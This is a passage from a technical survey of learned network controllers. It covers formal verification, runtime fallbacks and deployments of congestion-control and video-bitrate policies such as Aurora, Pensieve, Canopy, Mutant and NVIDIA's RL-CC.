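Hè and colleagues continued training Sage on recordings of its own behaviour in difficult conditions. This recovered only part of the missing throughput in the scenario with intermittent loss, and it made the gap between Sage and the best reference up to 15 times worse on ordinary traces. They explain that the same weights determine the policy's decisions in all conditions, so training it to send more during losses also changes what it does in other conditions.

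The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Sage's performance collapsed when Hè and colleagues retrained it only on difficult conditions, and Orca's performance on random traces collapsed when Chen and colleagues did the same. Keeping mostly ordinary traces in the training data, as Genet also does, seems to limit the loss.

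## Inspecting and verifying trained networks

Formal verification can prove that a policy never fails in a narrowly defined way, whereas a search for bad conditions can only prove that it fails somewhere. A researcher states a property, such as "after steady low delay and no loss, the sender does not cut its rate". A program called a solver then analyzes the network's weights and either proves that the property holds for every input in a chosen region or returns a counterexample, which is an input that violates it.

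### Proving a property of a two-unit network

Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, computes max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network of ReLU units therefore computes a function made of linear pieces, and a solver can check each piece exactly.

Suppose a tiny controller has two inputs, the queueing delay q and the change in delay since the last interval g, both in milliseconds. It has two ReLU units and one output:

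h₁ = max(0, q + g)

h₂ = max(0, q − g)

a = 5 − h₁ − h₂

The sender cuts its rate if a is negative. The property to prove is that it never does so when q is between 0 and 2 and g is between −1 and 1. Each unit is either on or off, which gives four cases:

| Units that are on | Where this happens | Formula for a | Lowest a in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | g between −q and q | 5 − 2q | 1 |
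| Only h₁ | g above q | 5 − q − g | 3 |
| Only h₂ | g below −q | 5 − q + g | 3 |
| Neither | q and g both 0 | 5 | 5 |

The output never falls below 1, so the property holds for queues of up to 2 ms. If the region is extended to q = 3 ms, the solver finds a counterexample at q = 3 and g = 0, where both units equal 3 and a is −1.

A faster method tracks only the range of each quantity. In the original region, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 3, so a lies between −1 and 5. This does not prove the property, because the calculation allows both units to reach 3 at once, which would require g to be both 1 and −1. Splitting the region at g = 0 proves it, because in each half one unit reaches at most 3 and the other at most 2, so a is never negative. Range tracking never misses a violation, but it may fail to prove a property that is true.

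The number of cases doubles with every ReLU unit, so Aurora's 48 units give about 280 trillion. Solvers can usually discard large groups of cases together, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially.

### Checking sequences of decisions

One bad decision by a congestion controller may do little damage if the next one corrects it, so researchers also want to verify sequences of decisions. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for this called whiRL. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, covered only the shortest possible sequences.

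To check k decisions in a row, whiRL joins k copies of the policy into one large neural network and adds rules that connect them. Aurora's input is a record of its last ten intervals, so the second copy must receive the first copy's record shifted by one interval, with one new entry. The new entry can be any measurement that the rules allow, including some that real networks would not produce. A proof therefore covers real networks too, but a counterexample may be a sequence that no real network would produce.

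whiRL can check safety properties, which require that a certain bad decision never occurs, and liveness properties, which require that a good decision eventually occurs. To disprove a liveness property, it looks for a loop in which the policy returns to an earlier input without making the good decision and so could repeat the same steps forever. Pensieve's inputs never repeat, because they include the number of chunks left in the video, which always falls. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore checked whether Pensieve makes a good decision within a fixed number of chunks.

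In the table, "low delay" means that every latency ratio in Aurora's record is between 1.00 and 1.01 and every latency gradient is within 0.01 of zero.

| Policy | Conditions | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Low delay, no loss | Eventually change the rate | No violation in loops of up to 10 decisions |
| Aurora | Low delay, no loss | Eventually raise the rate | Violated by a loop of 2 decisions |
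| Aurora | Low delay, at least half of packets lost | Cut the rate immediately | Violated by a single decision |
| Aurora | Low delay, at least half of packets lost | Eventually cut the rate | No violation in loops of up to 8 decisions; no answer for 9 or 10 within 24 hours |
| Pensieve | Fast downloads, at least one chunk in the buffer | Eventually leave the lowest quality | Violated at every length from 2 to 8 |
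| Pensieve | Slow downloads, one chunk in the buffer | Eventually choose the lowest quality | No violation at lengths from 2 to 8 |

In the two-decision loop, Aurora keeps cutting its rate on an uncongested link until it reaches the minimum and stays there. Real networks could produce the measurements in this loop, because a sender below the link's capacity gets low delay and no loss however slow it becomes. Aurora's inputs do not include its own rate, so it cannot detect that it is already slow.

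The first property in the table is much weaker than it sounds. A policy that always output 0.001 would satisfy it while raising its rate by only 0.0025% per interval.

The third result matters most for other traffic. On a link with a small buffer, a sender can lose half its packets while delay stays low, and whiRL found a case in which Aurora kept its rate despite high and fluctuating loss. But Aurora's training included random loss of only up to 5%, so it probably covered few such conditions. The property also assumes that congestion caused the losses. Slowing down would not help if radio interference caused them, and the solver cannot determine which assumption is right.

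In the longest counterexample for Pensieve, a 36-second video, every chunk after the first arrives at the lowest quality, even though each chunk takes less time to download than to play. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve avoids low buffers but wastes bandwidth because its reward penalises rebuffering so heavily. They also ran the checks during training. The Aurora properties that held at the end already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the others never held, so more training with the same reward might not have fixed the failing properties.

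These results apply to modified versions of the Aurora and Pensieve policies. The solver could not handle Aurora's original smooth activation function, so the researchers replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network, which then earned similar rewards. Pensieve normally outputs a probability for each bitrate, and the researchers made it always pick the most probable one. They warn that deployed systems may include manual rules that override the networks' decisions.

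At least one of the Aurora results is also unreliable. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a rival tool, reports that whiRL's designers confirmed a mistake in their papers, and attributes it to an incorrectly encoded property. A solver checks only the formula it receives, so if a requirement is translated incorrectly, the solver can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Checking loops of up to ten decisions also does not rule out longer ones. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a second version of whiRL that addresses this with k-induction, which it used on both Aurora and Pensieve. For example, if the solver proves that, from any starting point, Aurora cannot go three intervals in a row without cutting its rate under heavy loss, then it cannot go longer either, because any longer sequence would contain three such intervals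 in a row.

### Comparing a policy's decisions on two inputs

Each whiRL property requires someone to pick a situation and decide what the policy should do in it. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) argue that such checks cover little of a policy's input range. It is also hard to know the right bitrate for an arbitrary combination of buffer level and past throughput. It is easier to say how two decisions should relate, and their tool, diffRL, checks two kinds of relation:

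- **Monotonicity.** If the measured throughput rises and every other input stays the same, Pensieve should not choose a lower bitrate.
- **Robustness.** If the inputs change by a tiny amount, such as a measurement error, the decision should not change much.

The solver receives two copies of the policy. The first copy's inputs can take any value within their normal operating range, and the second copy's inputs may differ from the first copy's only in the way the property specifies. One proof can therefore cover a wide range of situations without listing each one.

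Solvers handle such a question best when it specifies which bitrate each copy selects, so diffRL splits it into one question for each forbidden pair of bitrates. Suppose the property allows a small input change to move Pensieve's choice by at most two quality levels. With six levels, 12 ordered pairs are further apart than that. For each pair, the solver looks for inputs that make the first copy choose one bitrate and the second copy the other. Any such inputs are a counterexample, and the property holds if the solver proves that none exist for any of the 12 pairs. Aurora outputs a number instead of choosing from a list, so diffRL compares the two copies' outputs directly.

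Zangooei and colleagues used three solvers, each limited to ten minutes per question. The solvers had different strengths, so one could sometimes answer a question that another could not. A property remains unproven if even one question goes unanswered and the other answers show no violation. The checks found counterexamples that the researchers describe as non-obvious and relevant to operation. Because the search was broad, some counterexamples may combine measurements that seldom occur together. An engineer can exclude those by narrowing the input range and running the check again.

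A policy that always chose 0.3 Mbps would be perfectly monotonic and robust, but useless. Zangooei and colleagues therefore treat checks of these properties as a supplement to performance tests.

### Verification during training

When verification fails, engineers know that the policy is flawed but not how to repair it. To address this, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) built verification into training in a system they first called *C3* and later renamed *Canopy*.

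Canopy modifies Orca, whose network outputs a number a between −1 and 1. Orca multiplies Cubic's window by 2^(2a), so it can shrink the window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold. In one test with low delay, Cubic's window was more than 100 packets, but Orca repeatedly cut it to fewer than 50 and left the link underused.

Yang and colleagues define two properties:

- **Performance.** If measured queueing delay has stayed in the top quarter of its range for several steps, the controller must not enlarge its window. If the delay has stayed in the bottom quarter, the controller must not shrink its window.
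- **Robustness.** If the delay measurement is wrong by up to 5%, the window must change by no more than 1%.

At each training step, Canopy uses range tracking to calculate the range of windows the network might set under a property's conditions. The score is the share of this range that the property allows. Suppose the queue is long, the previous window was 110 packets, Cubic proposes 100, and *a* could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.25. The new window would then be between 71 and 141 packets. The property allows only values up to 110, so the score is (110 − 71)/(141 − 71), or about 0.56.

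The training reward is 75% Orca's original reward and 25% this score. A partial score gives training more guidance than a pass or fail. But ranges of 111 to 120 packets and 300 to 400 packets both score zero, so the score does not show how far a range entirely outside the limit is from it.

To reduce the errors of range tracking, Canopy divides the range of delays into five slices during training and 50 during testing. Yang and colleagues tested it on 18 artificial bandwidth traces and four real ones, mostly from mobile networks. They report the share of slices for which the verifier could prove each half of the performance property:

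| Condition | Required behaviour | Orca | Canopy | Canopy decisions with all 50 slices proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long queue | Do not enlarge the window | 24–44% | 54–69% | 50–66% |
| Short queue | Do not shrink the window | 14–43% | 67–75% | 62–71% |

Verification succeeded on every slice for 44% to 70% of the decisions made by a separate version of Canopy trained for robustness, compared with less than 5% of Orca's. Adding random errors of up to 5% to the delay measurements reduced Orca's utilisation by as much as 18% and Canopy's by at most 2%.

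Canopy therefore satisfies its properties more often than Orca but does not guarantee them. Some unproven slices may still be safe, since range tracking overestimates how widely the network's output can vary. However, the percentages cover only situations that arose in the tests. At each decision, the verifier varied the delay but kept throughput, loss and the other inputs at their measured values, so a different throughput might have produced a different result.

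The performance property also reduced delay in ordinary use. With a buffer of one BDP, Canopy's 95th-percentile delay was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's, and it used slightly more of the link's capacity. With a buffer of five BDPs, the delay was 29% to 78% lower, but Canopy used 7.5% less of the capacity on highly variable links. Raising the verifier's score to 75% of the reward reduced delay by a further 42% and utilisation by 10.1%. Verification also slowed training to about a fifth of its normal speed.

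Chen and colleagues tested both controllers under normal conditions and found the opposite trade-off. Canopy used more of the link than Orca but built a longer queue. The two groups used different links and may have used differently trained versions of Canopy, so it is unclear how far the reduction in delay extends beyond the original tests.

Even perfect compliance with a rule could be harmful if the rule relies on a misleading measurement. The Sussex tests suggested that Orca can treat the added delay of a longer route as queueing delay. If Canopy measures queueing delay in the same way, its rule for long queues would prevent it from enlarging the window when the longer route requires a larger one.

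### Translating a network into a decision tree

Another way to inspect a policy is to replace its network with something people can read. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) presents Metis, which converts policies that run on a single device, including Pensieve's, into decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. A tree for a video player might first check whether the buffer holds less than eight seconds of video, then whether the last download was slower than 1 Mbps, and then choose a bitrate.

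The usual way to convert a trained network into a decision tree begins with running the network and recording its inputs and decisions. A program then looks for the question about the inputs that best separates situations in which the network made different choices. It repeats this within each group and removes questions that add little. Because the tree makes some decisions differently from the network, it soon reaches situations missing from the recordings. The program therefore runs the original network on those situations, adds its decisions to the data and rebuilds the tree.

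The trees that Metis produced contained well-known hand-written strategies as well as behaviour that its designers considered new. Replacing the neural networks of Pensieve and a traffic scheduler with trees cut decision times by a factor of up to 27 and resource use by a factor of up to 156.

Trees are also simpler to verify. Each path through the questions covers a simple region of inputs and ends in one decision, so a program can check every path that overlaps the region being verified. The resulting proof applies to the tree and not to the original network, so the tree has to be deployed instead of the network.

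A decision tree can agree with the network in most situations and still do worse in the few that matter most. For example, the simple formula that replaced Facebook's bitrate network did the most harm in sessions that were already going badly. Engineers who deploy a tree should therefore compare it with the network on difficult connections as well as on average.

### Why fairness is hard to verify

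The properties above all concern how one policy responds to its own measurements, but fairness depends on several senders and the queue they share. Aurora's network does not take a flow's rate as an input, so a property of the network alone cannot distinguish a flow with 80 Mbps from one with 20 Mbps. To verify fairness, the verifier would also have to track each flow's rate and calculate how the combined traffic affects delay and loss.

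Current solvers are poorly suited to those calculations. Aurora multiplies its current rate by a factor that depends on the network's output, so the solver would have to multiply two unknown quantities. Eliyahu and colleagues note that almost all available solvers accept only linear or piecewise-linear formulas. The problem would also be large. Three Aurora flows over ten intervals require 30 copies of the network, or 1,440 units, and whiRL timed out when checking one property with only nine copies.

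Most of the other policies are larger than Aurora. Orca and Canopy use two hidden layers of 256 units each, and Canopy tracks ranges with a fast but imprecise method because it has to repeat the check throughout training. According to Eliyahu and colleagues, verification tools in 2021 could handle networks of up to tens of thousands of units. The language model that Wu and colleagues adapted to choose bitrates is far larger, with seven billion parameters.

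A fairness proof would also hold only for the competitors and network conditions in the model. PCC Allegro's proof of equal shares, for example, assumes that every flow has the same loss rate, and Arun and colleagues found severe unfairness when the rates differed.

Jury avoids much of this difficulty by using a hand-written formula to divide bandwidth, which can be analysed without verifying the neural network. For policies without such a formula, a solver can still check some conditions that fairness requires, such as slowing down when heavy loss continues. A policy that passes this check may still divide bandwidth unequally, because flows that slow down and speed up by the same factors keep the same ratio between their rates.

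## Experiments with fallbacks and other limits on the policy

Formal verification leaves many properties of trained policies unproven, so some researchers add safeguards that operate while the policy runs. One kind switches to a fallback policy, a simple and well-tested algorithm, when the learned policy seems unreliable. Another restricts every decision the learned policy makes.

### Three alarms for an unreliable policy

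Rotman and colleagues added a fallback to Pensieve, the neural network that picks video bitrates. If an alarm persists, the player switches to a rule that chooses the bitrate from the buffer level alone. They compared three alarm signals:

- Unfamiliar observations. A one-class support vector machine, a standard method for finding outliers, learns a region that contains most of the training data and flags anything outside it. Its input is the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughput measurements, recorded after each of several consecutive chunks.
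- Disagreement among five policies. The five are copies of Pensieve trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If training has taught them what to do in a situation, they should assign similar probabilities to each bitrate.
- Disagreement among five value estimates. Five neural networks, again with different starting weights, estimate the future reward of a single policy.

The two disagreement signals are based on the idea that an unfamiliar network doesn't always lead to bad decisions. If the policies or value estimates still agree, the player can keep using Pensieve.

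To measure disagreement, the player discards the two outputs furthest from the average and adds up the distances of the other three from their own average. Value estimates of 20, 21 and 25, for example, have an average of 22, so the total is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. For policies, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If two policies choose the lower of two bitrates with 90% probability and a third does so with 30%, the total is about 0.57, compared with zero if all three agreed.

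A single odd measurement should not trigger the fallback. With the outlier detector, the player switches after three alarms in a row. With the other signals, it switches when the variance of the disagreement over the last five chunks stays above a threshold for a set number of chunks. The variance rule could miss a disagreement that is large but constant.

The outlier detector took less than eight seconds to train, compared with about eight hours for each policy and four for each value network. All three signals took at most 4 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible when a chunk lasts four seconds.

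### Results on familiar and unfamiliar networks

Rotman and colleagues used six sets of throughput traces. Two came from real mobile networks, 3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium. The other four were artificial, with each value drawn at random and independently of the one before. The researchers trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six, which gave 6 matching pairs of training and test data and 30 mismatched ones. The test video had 240 chunks and lasted about 16 minutes.

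To compare the signals fairly, they adjusted the thresholds for both kinds of disagreement until all three safeguards gave the same QoE on familiar networks. Otherwise, one safeguard could have looked better on unfamiliar networks only because it switched more readily everywhere.

When training and test data matched, Pensieve beat the buffer-based rule in all six tests. The safeguarded versions scored between the two because they sometimes switched away from Pensieve when it was still better.

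To score Pensieve on mismatched data, the researchers used a scale on which random bitrate choices score 0 and the buffer-based rule scores 1. Pensieve usually scored below 1 and sometimes far below 0. When it was trained on the Belgian traces or on one of the artificial sets, it scored below the rule in nine of ten tests.

All three safeguards improved Pensieve's worst, average and median scores over the 30 mismatched pairs. The table compares them with each other.

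| Alarm signal | Worst score | Average score | Median score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observations | Highest | Highest | Similar to value estimates | Below value estimates |
| Disagreement among policies | Far below the others | Below random choice | Slightly above the others | Below value estimates |
| Disagreement among value estimates | In between | In between | Similar to unfamiliar observations | Highest |

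Disagreement among policies was a poor warning signal. Rotman and colleagues suspect that separate training runs produce different good policies, which disagree even on familiar networks. The threshold for disagreement then has to be high to avoid constant false alarms, so the player misses real problems. The value networks avoid this problem because they all evaluate the same policy.

A player that always used the buffer-based rule would score 1 on every mismatched pair. The safeguards are useful only because the kind of network a player will run on is not known in advance.

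The results support the idea of a fallback, but they give little indication of how often it would help on real networks. Only two of the 30 mismatched pairs, Norway to Belgium and the reverse, used real recordings for both training and testing. The other 28 involved artificial traces that lacked the moment-to-moment correlation real connections usually have.

In *Pisces*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a similar arrangement for video calls. A learned policy runs when the network resembles its training environment, and a hand-written rule takes over otherwise. The policy learns from new environments in stages, so the system should need the rule less often over time. After each stage, however, the system needs a new definition of which networks count as familiar.

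### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold makes the player abandon the learned policy too often, while a high one lets a failing policy continue for too long. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of samples from a familiar network, each independently of the others. A player that switched at the first alarm would almost certainly abandon Pensieve at some point in a 240-chunk video. If it waited for three alarms in a row, the chance would fall to about 3%. The real figure would be higher because consecutive samples share most of their measurements, so false alarms cluster.

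Waiting to switch can also cause playback to freeze. Suppose bandwidth drops to 2 Mbps while the buffer holds eight seconds, and the policy keeps requesting four-second chunks at 3 Mbps. Each chunk takes six seconds to download, so the buffer falls to six seconds after the first chunk and four after the second, and playback freezes for two seconds during the third. Even if the detector raises an alarm after each of these chunks, the player switches only after the freeze.

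In practice, the first alarm may come even later. On the real traces, each sample contained five pairs of means and standard deviations. Each pair was calculated from ten measurements, and the whole sample covered the last 14 downloads, or almost a minute of video. A sudden drop in bandwidth changes only a few of these measurements at first.

With existing data, engineers can measure the harm from false alarms but not the harm from late ones, which depends on conditions they have not yet encountered. Rotman and colleagues let the operator decide how much everyday performance to give up for protection against rare failures.

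### Checking every bitrate before the download

A safeguard that checks each decision can act without waiting for a series of alarms. *SafeSABR* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one for video over Starlink, a network of low-orbit satellites. In the test recordings, the receiver changed satellites about 15 times in five minutes, and throughput could drop abruptly during a change.

SafeSABR trains its policy in the same two stages as SABR. The policy first learns to copy an expert algorithm that knows future throughput, and then trains with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, SafeSABR adds a penalty based on rebuffering in the worst tenth of training sessions. This discourages decisions that improve the average score but occasionally cause a very long freeze.

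When the policy requests a bitrate, a separate program called the auditor checks it. A predictor uses the last 75 seconds of data to produce a cautious estimate of the connection's capacity. The auditor allows a bitrate if

chunk size / predicted capacity ≤ buffer level − safety margin.

Suppose the policy requests a four-second chunk at 60 Mbps, which contains 240 megabits. The buffer holds five seconds, the safety margin is one second, and the predicted capacity is 40 Mbps. The download would take six seconds, but only four are available. At the next lower bitrate, 30 Mbps, it would take three seconds, so the player downloads that version. The auditor can never raise the bitrate, and if no bitrate passes the check, the player uses the lowest.

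Xie and colleagues tested the system in a simulator that replayed 79 recordings from Starlink terminals in the United States, Germany and Canada. They counted a session of about three minutes as having severe stalling if it had more than ten seconds of rebuffering in total.

| Algorithm | Average QoE | Average rebuffering per session | Sessions with severe stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLA | 4,109 | 1.4 s | 2.5% |
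| RobustMPC | 4,568 | 1.7 s | 3.8% |
| Pensieve | 4,645 | 20.5 s | 35.0% |
| SABR | 4,715 | 7.8 s | 22.8% |
| SafeSABR | 4,631 | 2.5 s | 7.2% |

SafeSABR reduced severe stalls by two thirds compared with SABR, while its QoE was 1.8% lower. The auditor accounted for most of the improvement. A policy that only copied the expert had severe stalls in 28.7% of sessions. Training with the extra penalty reduced this to 17.3%, while adding the auditor without that training reduced it to 9.7%. In the complete system, the auditor changed 4.3% of requests, or about two chunks per video.

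On one difficult recording, the auditor's few changes cut rebuffering from 31.4 to 2.9 seconds and nearly doubled the QoE.

The auditor does not guarantee safety, because its capacity estimate can be wrong. When throughput was in the lowest 30% of the test data, the estimate, which is meant to be cautious, was too high 69% of the time. In about a fifth of the evaluated decisions, the auditor approved a bitrate that was too high for the actual throughput and cut into the safety margin.

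RobustMPC, which involves no learning, had about half as many severe stalls as SafeSABR and a QoE only 1.4% lower. Even this small difference in QoE depends on the penalty for rebuffering. Xie and colleagues subtracted 40 points per second of rebuffering, a third of what one chunk at the highest bitrate earns. Pensieve's penalty per second equals the full value of such a chunk, which here would be 120 points. With that penalty, the same sessions would give SafeSABR 4,431 points and RobustMPC 4,429. SafeSABR might do better if trained with the higher penalty, but these results do not show a clear advantage over a cautious hand-written algorithm.

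### Choosing only among existing congestion controllers

Researchers can also limit a policy by restricting its options. *Mutant* (Pappone, Sacco and Esposito, 2025) presents a system that chooses which of several Linux kernel controllers sets the congestion window, and never sets the window itself. It makes this choice every 10 milliseconds. The prototype supports 11 controllers, including Cubic, Vegas and the second version of BBR. A newly selected controller starts with its predecessor's window. Mutant also saves each controller's internal state and restores it when that controller is selected again.

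Mutant learns during the connection. Its reward rises with throughput and falls with delay and loss. For each controller, it predicts the reward from current network measurements, which a neural network trained in advance has condensed from 55 numbers to 16. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty,

√(2 log t / n),

where t is the number of decisions so far and n is the number of times it has chosen that controller. Suppose that after 100 decisions, Mutant has used Cubic 80 times and expects a reward of 0.7, and has used Vegas 20 times and expects 0.5. The bonuses are 0.34 and 0.68, so the totals are 1.04 for Cubic and 1.18 for Vegas. Mutant tries Vegas again, although it expects a lower reward.

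Such experiments affect the user's connection and any flows that share the link. They also cannot stop once Mutant has found a good controller. Oracle's *bpftune using reinforcement learning in bpf* explains that a learner in a changing environment has to keep exploring because its old estimates may no longer be correct.

On paths between real servers in the United States and Europe, Mutant had 3.85% less delay than the second version of BBR, apparently the best controller in Mutant's pool, and 3.6% less than the average of four learned controllers, including Orca and Sage. Its throughput remained high. The researchers ran each 30-second test ten times.

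Pappone and colleagues found that Mutant did better with six controllers in its pool than with all 11. It ranked among the top 10% of controllers in a test environment about 71% of the time with six but only about 43% with 11, because it spent more time trying poor options. Mutant also did better when it switched controllers more often. In a separate test, it reached that group 56% of the time when it switched every 10 milliseconds and 13% when it switched once a second.

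The researchers chose each network's pool of six controllers in a preliminary run of 100 rounds. A new connection on an unknown path has had no such run, and a pool chosen for one path may not suit the next. The researchers also prove an upper bound on the probability of choosing the wrong pool. However, with 11 controllers and 100 rounds, the bound is far above 1 even in the most favourable case, so it guarantees nothing about the pools they used.

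Mutant chooses only among established controllers, but switching between them makes it behave differently from any one of them. On a path with a 40 ms RTT, it can switch four times before the sender receives an acknowledgement that reflects any of those choices. Cubic may need several seconds to complete the cycle of cuts and growth that evens out the shares of competing flows, and Mutant can interrupt that cycle at any point. Pappone and colleagues report that Mutant can even outperform every controller in its pool. Evidence that Cubic is safe on shared links therefore does not automatically apply to Mutant.

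Pappone and colleagues measured harm to other flows, using the definition by Ware and colleagues. On an emulated mobile link, flows that competed with Mutant lost between 9% and 31% of the throughput they had alone, and their delay rose by at most about 10%. The researchers call this negligible. Two identical flows that could each fill a link alone would each lose half their throughput when sharing it, so Mutant probably took less than an equal share, unless the other flows had left capacity unused when they were alone. The emulated networks had buffers of at least one BDP, but the worst harm to Cubic in the Sussex tests came from Orca and Astraea with buffers of 0.2 BDP.

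Limiting each decision may not limit the total effect. Orca can make only limited changes to Cubic's window each time, yet Mazilu and colleagues found that it could starve Cubic flows.

### When the fallback is worse than the policy

A fallback helps only if it suits the conditions that triggered it. When the capacity and base RTT of a link kept changing, Cubic did better than every learned controller in the Sussex tests, so it would have been a good fallback. With random loss and a constant base RTT, all the learned controllers beat Cubic. If an unusual loss rate had triggered the fallback under those conditions, switching to Cubic would have made a mediocre connection much worse.

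Video players have the same problem. On Puffer, the buffer-based rule stalled about five times as much as Gelato, the best learned policy. A detector that often raised false alarms there would have lost most of Gelato's advantage. In the trial with servers on several continents, Gelato stalled far more than the rule, and switching to the rule could have helped. A detector that only flags unfamiliar conditions gives no indication of which algorithm will handle them better.

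The player also needs a rule for returning to the learned policy, and Rotman and colleagues do not describe one. If the switch is permanent, a short disturbance near the start of a 16-minute video keeps the player on the fallback for almost the whole video. If the player returns as soon as conditions look familiar, it may switch back and forth.

The fallback can cause this oscillation because its choices affect the measurements. Small chunks, for example, often have lower measured throughput. Suppose the detector flags measurements from the policy's large chunks as unfamiliar, but not those from the fallback's smaller chunks. The alarm stops once the fallback takes over, the policy returns, and its next large chunks trigger the alarm again. Requiring a long period without alarms before each return would slow the cycle but also keep the better algorithm out of use for longer.

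### Harm that the sender cannot detect

Rotman and colleagues tested their alarms only on video and left other applications to future work. Even if such alarms carried over to congestion control, they could miss a sender that takes bandwidth from others, because they detect signs that a policy may be doing badly for its own user, and that sender may be doing very well.

In the Sussex tests with small buffers, Astraea took far more bandwidth than Cubic on a link within Astraea's training range. Astraea's own measurements would have shown high throughput and little delay, so an outlier detector might have found nothing unusual. Value estimates could also have agreed that the expected reward was high.

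Mutant has a similar limitation. Its reward contains no term for fairness, and Pappone and colleagues rely on packet loss to make it abandon a controller that is too aggressive. This works only if Mutant's own flow loses packets. If the competing flow suffers most of the losses, the reward gives Mutant little incentive to switch.

In the starvation proof by Arun and colleagues, each flow measures the same delays as it would if it ran alone, so no alarm that uses only these measurements can distinguish a starved flow from one on a slow link, or a flow that is starving its neighbour from one on a fast link. To detect the harm, the sender would need information from the other flow or from the router they share.

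## Learned controllers in service, and the rules for shared networks

A sender's own measurements may not show the harm it does to others, so it matters who deploys learned controllers and what rules they have to follow. Microsoft Teams is the clearest case of production use. NVIDIA has tried a learned controller on a cluster of 64 computers, and Meta published a prototype that it hoped to test in production.

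### Video calls on Microsoft Teams

A video call can't be downloaded in advance, so the software has to keep matching the video's data rate to the connection. It relies on a bandwidth estimator, an algorithm that estimates how much data the bottleneck can carry. An estimate that is too high makes a queue form and the conversation lag, while one that is too low makes the picture worse than necessary.

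Microsoft researchers turned to recorded calls after a disappointing experience with simulation in a 2021 contest. *ACM MMSys 2024 Bandwidth Estimation in Real Time Communications Challenge* (2024), which announces a later contest, explains that bandwidth estimators trained in simulation may not be the best ones in real use, because simulators differ from real networks and network measurements are a poor guide to what people see and hear. The 2024 contest used offline reinforcement learning, the method behind Sage, on data from Teams calls. The reward came from audio and video quality scores that correlate closely with people's ratings.

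*Offline to Online Learning for Real-Time Bandwidth Estimation* (Gottipati, Khairy and colleagues, 2023) describes a more cautious system, Merlin. It trains a neural network on call logs to imitate a hand-written bandwidth estimator, without experiments on live connections. Engineers can then adapt the model to a user's network by training it on more data instead of adjusting the rules by hand.

*Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation for Quality of Experience Optimization in Real-Time Video Communication* (2025) reports that a learned bandwidth estimator now runs in the production version of Teams. Its designers trained it by offline reinforcement learning on about a million call traces. It produces an estimate every 60 ms, and each one takes less than a millisecond to compute. In a two-week A/B test, the rate of calls that people judged poor was 11.41% lower, in relative terms, than with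 the existing estimator. Video quality improved, while audio quality hardly changed. The designers released the estimator in stages and monitored call quality throughout.

*Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which appeared three months earlier, contradicts this by listing Teams, Google Hangouts and Tencent Meeting as applications that use hand-written rules. The later paper is better evidence for Teams because it describes its authors' own deployment. The earlier paper also mentions Loki, a research system that combines features copied from a hand-written algorithm with a model that learns online.

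The Teams results measure call quality but not the effect on other traffic sharing the link, such as a stranger's download. However, taking extra bandwidth benefits a call less than it benefits a large download, because a call needs only a limited rate and any queue it builds also delays the conversation.

### NVIDIA's controller for data centres

RL-CC is a learned congestion controller for data centres that Chen Tessler and colleagues first developed in simulation. In *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022) moved it to real network cards, which transfer data directly between the memories of different computers at 100 gigabits per second. A round trip takes around 10 microseconds, compared with 40 milliseconds on the example path used earlier, so the controller has to run on the card itself and decide within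 about 2 microseconds.

RL-CC's reward is

−(T − max(d − β, 0) × √x)²,

where x is the flow's rate as a share of the link's capacity and d is the RTT divided by the base RTT. The team set T to 0.064 and β to 1.5. The highest possible reward is zero.

If 64 flows share a link equally, √x is 1/8, and the reward reaches zero when d is about 2.01. At that RTT, (d − β)√x is 0.128 for a flow with 1/16 of the link. This is above T, so training pushes the flow to slow down. For a flow with 1/256 of the link, the value is 0.032, which is below T, so training pushes it to speed up. Flows with the same d can all get the best reward only if their shares are equal.

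Aurora earns a higher reward for taking a larger share, and its inputs omit the sending rate. RL-CC's inputs include the difference between T and the product, which depends on the rate. RL-CC changes its rate only by multiplying it. Chiu and Jain proved that this cannot even out shares if every sender uses the same factor, but RL-CC's large and small flows can choose different factors.

The neural network was too slow for the card. Even a simplified version of the original took 450 microseconds per decision, and a smaller network took 17. Fuhrer and colleagues therefore trained a set of gradient-boosted trees to imitate the smaller network. The first decision tree approximates the network's output, each further tree corrects part of the remaining error, and the card adds up the results. With at most ten trees, each at most four levels deep, a decision took 0.9 microseconds.

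Both versions performed almost identically in a simulation that gave each 2 microseconds to decide. On seven real cards, with several senders and one receiver, the slower version failed. The table gives goodput as a percentage of the link's capacity.

| Flows | Goodput, neural network | Packets lost per flow, neural network | Goodput, trees | Packets lost per flow, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91% | 0 | 86% | 0 |
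| 64 | 31% | 60,000 | 86% | 1.6 |
| 128 | 39% | 16,000 | 85% | 7.0 |

A policy that worked well in simulation overloaded a real link because it made its decisions about 16 microseconds later than the trees did.

Fuhrer and colleagues then ran the trees on the 64-computer cluster and compared them with two hand-written controllers. DCQCN, which many data centres use, slows down when switches mark packets to signal a growing queue. Swift adjusts its rate according to the difference between the measured delay and a target delay. The comparison with Swift is less certain because the team had no official version and wrote its own.

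When many computers sent data to one, DCQCN had slightly higher goodput than RL-CC but much higher latency. With 128 flows, DCQCN lost 886 packets per flow, while RL-CC and Swift lost none. With 4,096 flows, DCQCN lost 25.7 packets per flow, Swift lost 9.1 and RL-CC lost 2.8. When every computer sent data to every other, RL-CC beat DCQCN on both goodput and latency. RL-CC did less well in a test with 32-byte messages, where it reduced its rate unnecessarily.

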